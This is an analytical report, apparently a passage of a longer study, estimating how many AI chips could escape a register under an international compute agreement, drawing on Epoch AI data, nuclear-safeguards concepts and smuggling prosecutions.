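# How many AI chips could go unaccounted for under an agreement on computing power

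## What it means for a chip to be unaccounted for

AI chips are processors built mainly for training or running AI models. Engineers also call them accelerators, or GPUs, because many descend from graphics processors. Developers use large fleets of them to do research, train models and run products built on those models, according to *AI Chip Users* by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of the industry's computing capacity. Most of that capacity worldwide consists of chips from Nvidia, an American company.

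Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of AI chips, so several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling the chips. Such an agreement needs a count of the chips and a way to check it. Some chips will always be missing from the count, and the agreement fails if enough of them are used together to train a model it forbids.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips first, rather than data centres. Distributed training will let many data centres work together on one model, and a secret data centre may be hard to detect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the paper adds that many data centres do no AI training. Chips, however, come from a narrow supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026),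 the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Monitors at a small number of factories could therefore see nearly every new chip before it is shipped.

### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, and the speed of a chip is the number it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Agreements can cap either. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above a limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and two of them would also cap processing speed. A cap on total FLOP does not by itself set a number of chips, because half as many chips can do roughly the same work in twice the time.

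Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading, so counts are usually converted into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts 400 older A100 chips from one smuggling case into only 126 H100-equivalents, and about 50,000 chips allegedly missing from a cloud company, most of them from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, into about 111,000.

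The conversion also depends on how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number, because chips process shorter numbers faster. Epoch AI's smuggling report compares chips by their 8-bit speed, whereas an earlier Epoch AI estimate, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), used 16-bit speed. A chip that gains less speed than the H100 from the shorter format counts as fewer H100-equivalents when compared by 8-bit speed than by 16-bit speed, so totals from different years do not always match.

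### A register and its inspectors

Under the agreement, each government declares its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras, mainly to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. New chips are registered at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry of unique identifiers that tracks each chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction, and compares it to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium.

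Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin this work immediately if governments let them in. Their more technical alternative uses the chip itself to confirm its location. Servers around the world exchange signals with the chip and time its replies, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Today's chips do not resist tampering well enough for this. Anyone who extracted a chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign its replies, could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

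Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three jobs: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the forbidden run gets smaller, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. But if monitoring of new production works, the search only has to cover chips made before the agreement began.

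A chip is unaccounted for when the verifier, the body that checks compliance, knows or estimates that the chip exists but cannot match it to a confirmed location. This can happen for innocent reasons.

### Four conditions

Reports on missing chips often merge four conditions, and a single chip can be in several of them at once.

In the mildest sense, a chip is unaccounted for when the analyst does not know who owns it. By Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies. About a quarter of Nvidia's share of the stock has no full breakdown by owner. Epoch AI thinks most of this may belong to neoclouds, which are smaller firms that rent out AI chips, and there are at least dozens of them. Epoch AI's charts also put Tesla under "Other" for visual simplicity, although Tesla has told its investors how much capacity it has. Tom's Hardware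 reported in December 2025 that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, which makes the final owner harder to trace.

A chip may also be unaccounted for because its location is unknown, even if its owner is known. Based on public sources, this is true of most of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that almost 78 percent of the chips have a known owner, but that Epoch AI has identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and much of the difference is presumably made up of chips in ordinary company data centres.

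Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is harder to classify. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reporting that Epoch AI cites. The remaining processors, roughly 50,000, have an owner on record but no confirmed location. Some may have gone to China, though Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. US officials made an in-person check in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The matter was still open in November 2026, when Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

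A diverted chip is one that went to a buyer or country other than the declared one, usually against export rules. This tells us little about whether anyone can find it now. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Those chips probably reached China in breach of US rules, but outsiders can still identify the buyers. If China joined an agreement and declared the chips, inspectors could register them like any others. Nuclear inspectors use "diversion" differently. In the *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), it typically means removing material from peaceful use, for weapons or for unknown purposes.

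Hiding a chip requires intent. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, describes one alleged case. Prosecutors allege that the accused bought servers in the name of a company in Southeast Asia, sent them on to China in unmarked boxes, and staged thousands of non-working replicas for auditors to inspect. Before a visit by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded one of the accused and a broker preparing the replicas, which included using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors have not yet proven any of this in court.

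If the allegations are true, those chips were both diverted and hidden from American officials and the manufacturer's compliance staff. This would not show whether the Chinese government knew about them. A state could also hide chips without diverting any, by buying or making them lawfully and then leaving them off its declaration.

A chip whose owner is unknown has not necessarily been hidden. Suppose a cloud firm in Rotterdam buys 500 chips through a server maker and rents them to local customers. No analyst has heard of the firm, so its chips fall under "Other". An inspector with the server maker's delivery list could find the chips in an afternoon and add them to the register, without any change at the firm.

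Confusing the conditions can also make the problem look too small. Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and offer this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound holds only if no company with a known fleet helps hide chips. But Scher and Thiergart assume that the likely cheaters are well-resourced states, and a state could use the fleets of its own well-known companies.

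None of the four conditions establishes who is using a chip. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not establish who uses it either, since customers can rent it remotely. A chip can therefore be in the right hall with the right serial number while someone unknown to the inspectors is using it. To detect this, inspectors would have to monitor what the chips are doing as well as count them.

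### Correctness and completeness

The terms "correct" and "complete", from nuclear inspection, can also describe a register of chips. The register is correct if every chip on it is at its listed location, and complete if no chips are missing from it. Under its comprehensive agreements with states, the IAEA has the right and the obligation to verify both (IAEA, 2013). The first check gives assurance that nobody has taken declared material for weapons, and the second that there are no undeclared nuclear activities.

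An inspector tests correctness by visiting a listed hall, counting the machines, reading their serial numbers and checking that they work. The staged servers in the American case were meant to defeat this kind of test, and they might well fool someone who only counts boxes.

Inspectors checking whether a country's declaration is complete have no list of places to visit. A country could declare ten data centres, pass every inspection, and keep an eleventh secret. The IAEA faced the same difficulty in the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material was found at undeclared locations in some states with comprehensive agreements. It responded with a programme to strengthen its inspections, which led in 1997 to a model for additional agreements with states. Even so, according to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, nobody can check completeness effectively unless the inspected state cooperates closely.

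Chips can at least be checked by arithmetic. The number ever made, minus those that have failed or been scrapped, should equal the number on the register. Any error in the production figure carries over into the difference between the two. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its ownership data because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had added around 1 million nonexistent H100-equivalents, with no known owner or location, to the estimated world total, an increase of about 5 percent.

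### One percent of twenty million

That correction implies a world stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. A register that covered 99 percent of that stock would miss 200,000 of them, though 99 percent is very good coverage and might satisfy an auditor.

A single cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents would be large. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates for OpenAI, had about 250,000 in September 2025. Tesla put its entire training capacity at 120,000 in the same month. On Epoch AI's median estimate, chips smuggled into China made up only about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but that was comparable to the entire stock of xAI, a leading American developer, at the time.

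The risk from a given percentage of missing chips depends largely on who has them. One government with 200,000 chips may be a serious danger, while the same number spread evenly across 2,000 firms is an administrative nuisance unless somebody links them together for distributed training.

A fixed percentage also allows more missing chips as the stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024. If the stock doubled to 40 million, the same 1 percent would be 400,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, so the same number of missing chips could do more harm later than now.

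Working out what share of missing chips an agreement could tolerate requires knowing the total stock of chips, the number missing from the register, and the number that a forbidden run takes. If a single actor might hold all the missing chips, there must be fewer of them than the run takes, so the largest tolerable share is the number of chips for the run divided by the total stock. With invented figures, if the stock is 20 million chips, the limit is 1 percent for a run that takes 200,000 chips and 0.1 percent for one that takes 20,000. If no actor could gather more than a tenth of the missing chips, both limits would be ten times higher. That assumption is risky when the suspect is a state, which may be able to pool what its companies and smugglers hold separately.

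## Production and ownership records

No company or government publishes a count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, based mainly on what chip companies tell their investors. This estimate is the best public substitute for the production count that an agreement would start from.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. Its database lists 541,000 Nvidia B300s for the third quarter of 2025, which at $43,000 each comes to about $23 billion. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so this entry adds 1.37 million H100-equivalents to the stock.

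The estimated number of chips sold depends heavily on the price. Nvidia's recent flagship chips seem to have no list price, large buyers presumably get discounts, and some of the revenue is for complete servers. Epoch AI estimates revenue from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) at about $126 billion, excluding the versions made for China. That equals 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. The model therefore uses a range for each uncertain input, repeatedly draws values from those ranges, and reports the median result with the 5th and 95th percentiles.

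Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments outside China by October 2025 at 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips, compared with the model's estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. An agreement would have to define what counts as one chip before anyone could compare records.

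Google does not disclose how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it has. It buys them through the chip designer Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, including networking products. Epoch AI attributes about 65 percent of this revenue to custom processors, and most of that to Google. It estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's likely profit margin to the production cost, which it estimates from the prices of silicon, memory and packaging. For the v7, the newest model in the 2025 data, this gives a price of about $12,000. One research firm has put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50 percent more chips.

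This sort of inference greatly overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million, based partly on satellite images and company statements about two large campuses. A month later, Amazon told investors in one sentence of an earnings release that it had 1.4 million. The difference was equivalent to about 730,000 H100s.

### The total and its margin

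Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, over 10 million of them in that year. It gives no error range for this total, but according to its *AI Chip Sales*, most individual entries could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The total is less uncertain in percentage terms than the individual entries, because some of their errors cancel. The median estimates for Nvidia, which are among the more reliable, add up to 11.4 million H100-equivalents through October 2025. The low values add up to 9.6 million and the high values to 13.4 million. The true range must be narrower than that, though perhaps not by much, because a price estimate that is too high in one quarter is probably too high in the next. A fair guess for the margin on the world total is 10 percent, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

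The total also counts chips that have since broken down or been retired. This matters little for computing power, because sales have grown so fast. In Epoch AI's database, the chips that Nvidia and Google sold from 2022 to the end of 2023 amount to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8 percent of the stock, and much of that is probably still running. But there are more than 3 million of these chips, about 15 percent of all those in the database, and an inspector would have to find out what happened to each one.

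Counting unsold inventory, by contrast, would raise Epoch AI's figures, which leave it out. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion, about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that about 700,000 H200 chips were in inventory at the start of 2026. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so these chips alone would add 3.5 percent to the stock.

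Chips counted as sold may not be in use yet. A sale is recorded when the chip company delivers to its first customer, often a firm that assembles servers. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and operation. On that assumption, the other 4 million sold by then were in crates, server factories and unfinished data centres. Even if nobody had hidden any chips, an inspector who visited every working data centre would have missed a fifth of the stock.

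Epoch AI omits some makers altogether, including Microsoft, Intel, several start-ups and Meta, which has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own, much slower chips. Epoch AI thinks the omitted makers account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, but describes its research on this as fairly shallow.

### Chinese-made chips

Uncertainty about Chinese production is modest compared with the world total but large compared with China's own stock. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its estimate of production by Huawei, the leading Chinese maker. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would produce about 805,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000 and the US Commerce Department expected 200,000. Epoch AI chose 800,000 and suspects that the Commerce Department's figure covers only chips made entirely within China.

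The conversion to H100-equivalents is also uncertain. Published speeds for one common Ascend model range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. No 8-bit speed is available for its successor, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000. If the Commerce Department's number covered all of that output, the total would have been at most about 150,000. The difference of 380,000 is only 2 percent of the world stock, but a third of what Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners.

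Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, publishes unit figures in its annual report, from which Epoch AI infers that it sold about 110,000 AI accelerators in 2025. Each has about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so together they add fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents to the count. But Bloomberg has reported that Cambricon has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, so an error in counting its chips could soon matter more.

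Broader definitions give much wider ranges. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, includes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent through the cloud. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chips that Chinese firms rent from abroad would appear on another country's declaration.

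### Whose chips they are

Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a named owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to "chips" throughout, although Epoch AI's headline figures are in H100-equivalents.

It is unclear from the total which unit they used, because the two counts are close. The entries in Epoch AI's January 2026 database stop in autumn 2025 for most makers and still include the old estimate for Amazon. They add up as follows.

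| Maker | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All five | 20.7 | 18.1 |

Huawei's chips and the models Nvidia made for the Chinese market total about 3 million chips, but only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent of total computing power, which is also about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

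The 15.7 million is also in H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American companies with the largest fleets of data centres ("hyperscalers"), owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding about 550,000 H100-equivalents for xAI and 850,000 for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, to the hyperscalers' total gives almost exactly 15.7 million.

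The number of physical chips that someone would have to find differs from the number of H100-equivalents. China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents are about 3 million physical chips. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other owners are perhaps 2.4 million chips, if those owners have the same mix of Nvidia models as everyone else outside China.

All these figures describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated to November 2026, gives no new total but reports that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At 2.5 times growth a year, total sales in 2026 would be about 25 million H100-equivalents, and the stock at the end of the year would be about 45 million. If the share without a named owner stayed the same, that part of the stock would be 10 million.

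Much of the 15.7 million counted as traced is based on estimates. Nvidia tells investors that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this among the companies, which for 2025 gives Microsoft about 21 percent of the revenue and Meta about 13 percent. It then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. The sources can differ widely. Meta said in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Omdia may have counted only part of the year. The figures for xAI and CoreWeave are firmer because they come from particular data centres and from company filings.

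By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI has located 15 percent of the stock, which would be about 3 million H100-equivalents. Five sites could make up half of that: xAI's two in Memphis, Amazon's two largest Trainium2 campuses and Stargate in Abilene.

### From 4.5 million to one million

Koopmanschap and Barten give no calculation for reducing 4.5 million to about a million, but Epoch AI's notes on the smaller owners make a rough one possible.

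CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 have fewer than 850,000 H100-equivalents in total. Tesla reported 120,000. Nvidia attributes 15 percent of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its name for projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. That would be roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, has about 44,000.

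If none of these groups overlap, they cover about 2 million of the 3.36 million and leave 1.3 million. But many of the sovereign projects belong to neoclouds, and if the overlap were complete, about 2.2 million would remain. Reducing the remainder to one million also requires treating all of China's 1.12 million as accounted for, although Epoch AI does not divide that figure among companies. A remainder of one million is therefore possible but optimistic, and someone would still have to name the owners within each group.

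A remainder of this kind reflects how much public sources cover. Another month of reading company filings would shrink it without changing the number of hidden chips. Most of the chips in it are probably in use at ordinary businesses, though it likely includes some smuggled chips too.

The number of hidden chips could exceed the untraced portion even if no known company helps its government, because the traced portion is based on estimated shares of revenue. If the estimates for the hyperscalers were 5 percent too high, about 700,000 H100-equivalents would belong to someone else. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia never credited its largest customers with chips that actually went to China. Chips that a maker produced without any analyst noticing would not be included in the 20.2 million, so tracing those chips would not reveal them.

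### An error the size of a data centre

In June 2025 the world's largest AI data centre had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That was 1.5 percent of the stock at the end of the year.

If a government left a cluster of that size off its declaration and every other chip in the world was registered, the register would list 19.7 million chips. An inspector who compared this with a production estimate of 20 million, give or take 2 million, would have no reason to suspect anything. To notice the missing cluster by subtraction alone, the inspector would need an estimate accurate to within 1.5 percent, or 0.7 percent if the total stock were 45 million.

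Public estimates have been much less accurate than that. Epoch AI's model fell 460,000 chips below Huang's Blackwell figure, a gap of almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which was only partly offset by an overcount of about 300,000 Hoppers. The original Trainium2 estimate was 730,000 too high, and the mistake over Oracle's chips came to about 1 million. Each of these errors is larger than xAI's two Memphis data centres combined. Analysts found them because a company happened to publish a number or somebody rechecked a subtraction.

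### What makers' own records would add

Nvidia presumably knows how many chips it has shipped. If an agreement let inspectors see Nvidia's records, and those of Broadcom, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, they would no longer have to guess at prices and product mixes, and most of the errors described so far would disappear.

A list of every chip by serial number, date and first buyer would let inspectors identify which chips were missing, rather than only estimate the percentage. If 3,000 chips from a delivery to one firm were not on the register, inspectors could ask that firm about them. If they found a chip whose number was on no list, they would know that someone had altered the number or that a factory was making chips without recording them. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking of production.

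Suppliers' records could expose a chip maker that falsified its own. Each AI chip with fast memory requires a certain amount of that memory, packaging and advanced silicon, so suppliers' deliveries should match the number of finished chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking chip-sales estimates as one use of its component data. Since the memory makers and TSMC are separate companies, a false production figure would have to agree with the records of several companies to go undetected.

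Chips become harder to trace once they reach a server maker such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's annual report describes its revenue from final buyers as an estimate based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Nvidia estimates, for example, that 76 percent of the data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. An agreement would therefore also need delivery records from the server makers and their distributors. Even these records would show only the declared buyer, which may be a front in a smuggling scheme.

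Resale is harder to track, because the seller may be a small firm with no duty to report. CoreWeave had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes that it retired about half of them during the following year. A retired chip may go to a scrapyard, a storeroom or a second-hand dealer, and the maker's records don't show which. Inspectors could insist on seeing a chip destroyed before they removed it from the records, but only once the agreement took effect.

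Older chips have had the most time to change hands. According to Epoch AI's database, Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. The database doesn't include earlier sales, although Nvidia first shipped the A100 in 2020. Together, the A100s in the database would have roughly as much computing power as the largest data centre of mid-2025. It is unlikely that anyone could gather them all, but if an agreement treated them as untraceable, they alone would leave more than 1 percent of the total stock of computing power unaccounted for.

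Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei used silicon from TSMC and imported memory, so those suppliers' records should contain some trace of its earlier production. As Chinese factories take over making these parts, the records that could confirm Huawei's figures will increasingly belong to other Chinese companies. Those records would be less useful if the inspectors' main worry is that the Chinese government is hiding chips, because the government has influence over both Huawei and its Chinese suppliers.

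## Court cases, market reports and trade statistics

Smuggling into China has left more public evidence than any other way AI chips go missing. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, which gave prosecutors and journalists reason to track the chips that went there anyway. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world stock, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of the AI computing power in China.

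The central estimate is more than twice the capacity of the largest data centre of mid-2025, so it matters how much of it rests on assumption rather than evidence. Epoch AI blended two estimates. For the first, it scaled up a list of alleged diversions to allow for unnoticed cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by a guess at how many each sells, which gave about 700,000.

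### The known cases

Epoch AI lists twelve alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, ranging from a college student with six chips to a scheme worth billions of dollars. Together they add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of those H100-equivalents.

Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The company is not a defendant. Assuming that half of the chips were B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion worth of servers would contain roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

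Prosecutors say specifically that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, which would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the same price and mix of models. For the rest, they allege more generally that the Southeast Asian company that ordered the servers could not have stored or used so many, and that most went on to China through brokers. Grunewald, in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), also notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

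The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment accuses him of making false statements to a US Commerce Department officer in December 2025, during an inspection meant to check on servers that had already gone to China. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The sales manager was a fugitive when the US Department of Justice announced the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many chips reached China.

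The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. It concerns about 50,000 processors that Nvidia did not find in its first audit. Epoch AI lists them as 111,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald reports that Nvidia carried out the audit in late 2025 at the American government's request. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them later said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

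Nvidia now says it has visited further Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the US Justice Department has taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department. If Nvidia's later count is right, the 50,000 chips were never diverted, and the auditors had started with an incomplete list of addresses. Epoch AI's total of known cases would then fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

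Outsiders cannot check that count, and Nvidia is not neutral, because Megaspeed was one of its biggest customers in Southeast Asia.

Further allegations have appeared since Epoch AI made its list. According to press reporting that Grunewald cites, the same executive, Alice Huang (no relation), helped arrange chip shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The claim rests on two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of the chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases. According to Moon (2026), in *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*, Bloomberg has since traced a network of companies linked to her, and some of the smuggled chips were reportedly in a Shanghai data centre. If none of the 240,000 chips were already on Epoch AI's list, and each was only as fast as an H100,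 they would nearly double the list's total.

The United States also arrested a California man in the autumn of 2026, accused of smuggling AI servers worth more than $300 million to China (Popa, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, 2026). At the Supermicro price, the servers amount to about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

### How many cases go unseen

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling from the known cases. It first discounts these cases, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China, along with between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. It then applies a general accuracy rate to the reporting, with a median of 80 percent. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that has been discovered.

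A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. Supermicro then contributes about 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,000 and the ten smaller cases 30,000, or 191,000 in all. Eighty percent of that is 153,000. The total now depends on the detection rate:

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
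| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25 percent. Its simulation, which draws from each full range, gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000. Uncertainty about the individual cases affects the total much less than uncertainty about the detection rate. Using the lowest values for both Supermicro and Megaspeed instead of the highest would divide the total by almost three, while raising the detection rate from 10 to 80 percent would divide it by eight.

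Epoch AI gives two versions of the detection range. In the main text it is 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25, and in a note it is 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5. The central estimate would be nearly the same with either, but under the rough calculation, the lowest plausible total is 190,000 with the main text's range and 255,000 with the note's.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, because that would require knowing how many chips are smuggled in total. Epoch AI instead uses studies of other offences, which suggest that about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud is detected. It expects a higher rate for chips than for drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also find that person's earlier shipments. This is sensible, but Epoch AI needs the share of chips detected, which may be quite different from the share of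 smugglers caught. If big schemes attract more attention, investigators may already know about most of the smuggled chips while missing most of the smugglers. However, the largest operations may also have the best protection.

A single new case can also change the estimate substantially. Without the Supermicro case, the same rough calculation at 25 percent detection would give about 270,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the estimate with the case included. The median for 2025 in ChinaTalk's own model also rose, from 240,000 to 312,000, when news of the case broke. A new indictment can mean that there is more smuggling than analysts thought, or that investigators have found a larger share of it. If a model keeps the detection rate fixed, a new indictment always raises its estimate of total smuggling.

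### Dealers and their stock

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found almost 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, built a model mainly from such reports. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips a year each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year in total. The low ends of the ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and the high ends 1.8 million. The published median for 2024, which also allows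 for larger schemes run through cloud companies, is about 140,000.

The sales figures are the weakest part of this estimate. Press reports suggested that an average vendor sold about 200 restricted chips a year, and at that rate 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000. Grunewald and Fist used 200 as the bottom of their range because journalists had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They reasoned that a few large dealers might account for much of the trade. Cases made public since then make this more plausible, but relying on this assumption means that most of the estimated total comes from sales nobody has observed.

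As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, those listing servers had about 1,200 chips on average, and those listing cards had about 400. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips, close to the model's median. They call this data patchy and likely unreliable. Only some sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and two brokers can advertise the same chips.

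Epoch AI uses the CNAS vendor numbers for 2024 and widens the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025. It allows much larger sales per dealer for April to July 2025. The United States had just restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and Chinese buyers turned to smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth in those months, and that one of them sold about $400 million worth. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and scales up its result to include chips that buyers bring in themselves.

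Epoch AI's model based on known cases gives a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and its model based on dealers gives 230,000 to 2.3 million. These ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped even if one model were badly wrong.

Epoch AI combined the two models by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the pair, giving more weight to the model based on known cases. The combined median of 660,000 is nevertheless closer to the dealer model's 700,000. Epoch AI explains that both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging draws from them raises the median and narrows the range. As a result, the low end of the combined range is 290,000, higher than in either model alone. If Epoch AI had taken each draw from one model or the other instead of averaging, the range would have been roughly 200,000 to 2 million. That wider range seems to represent the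 uncertainty better, because the two models are competing estimates of the same quantity.

### Three estimates from much the same evidence

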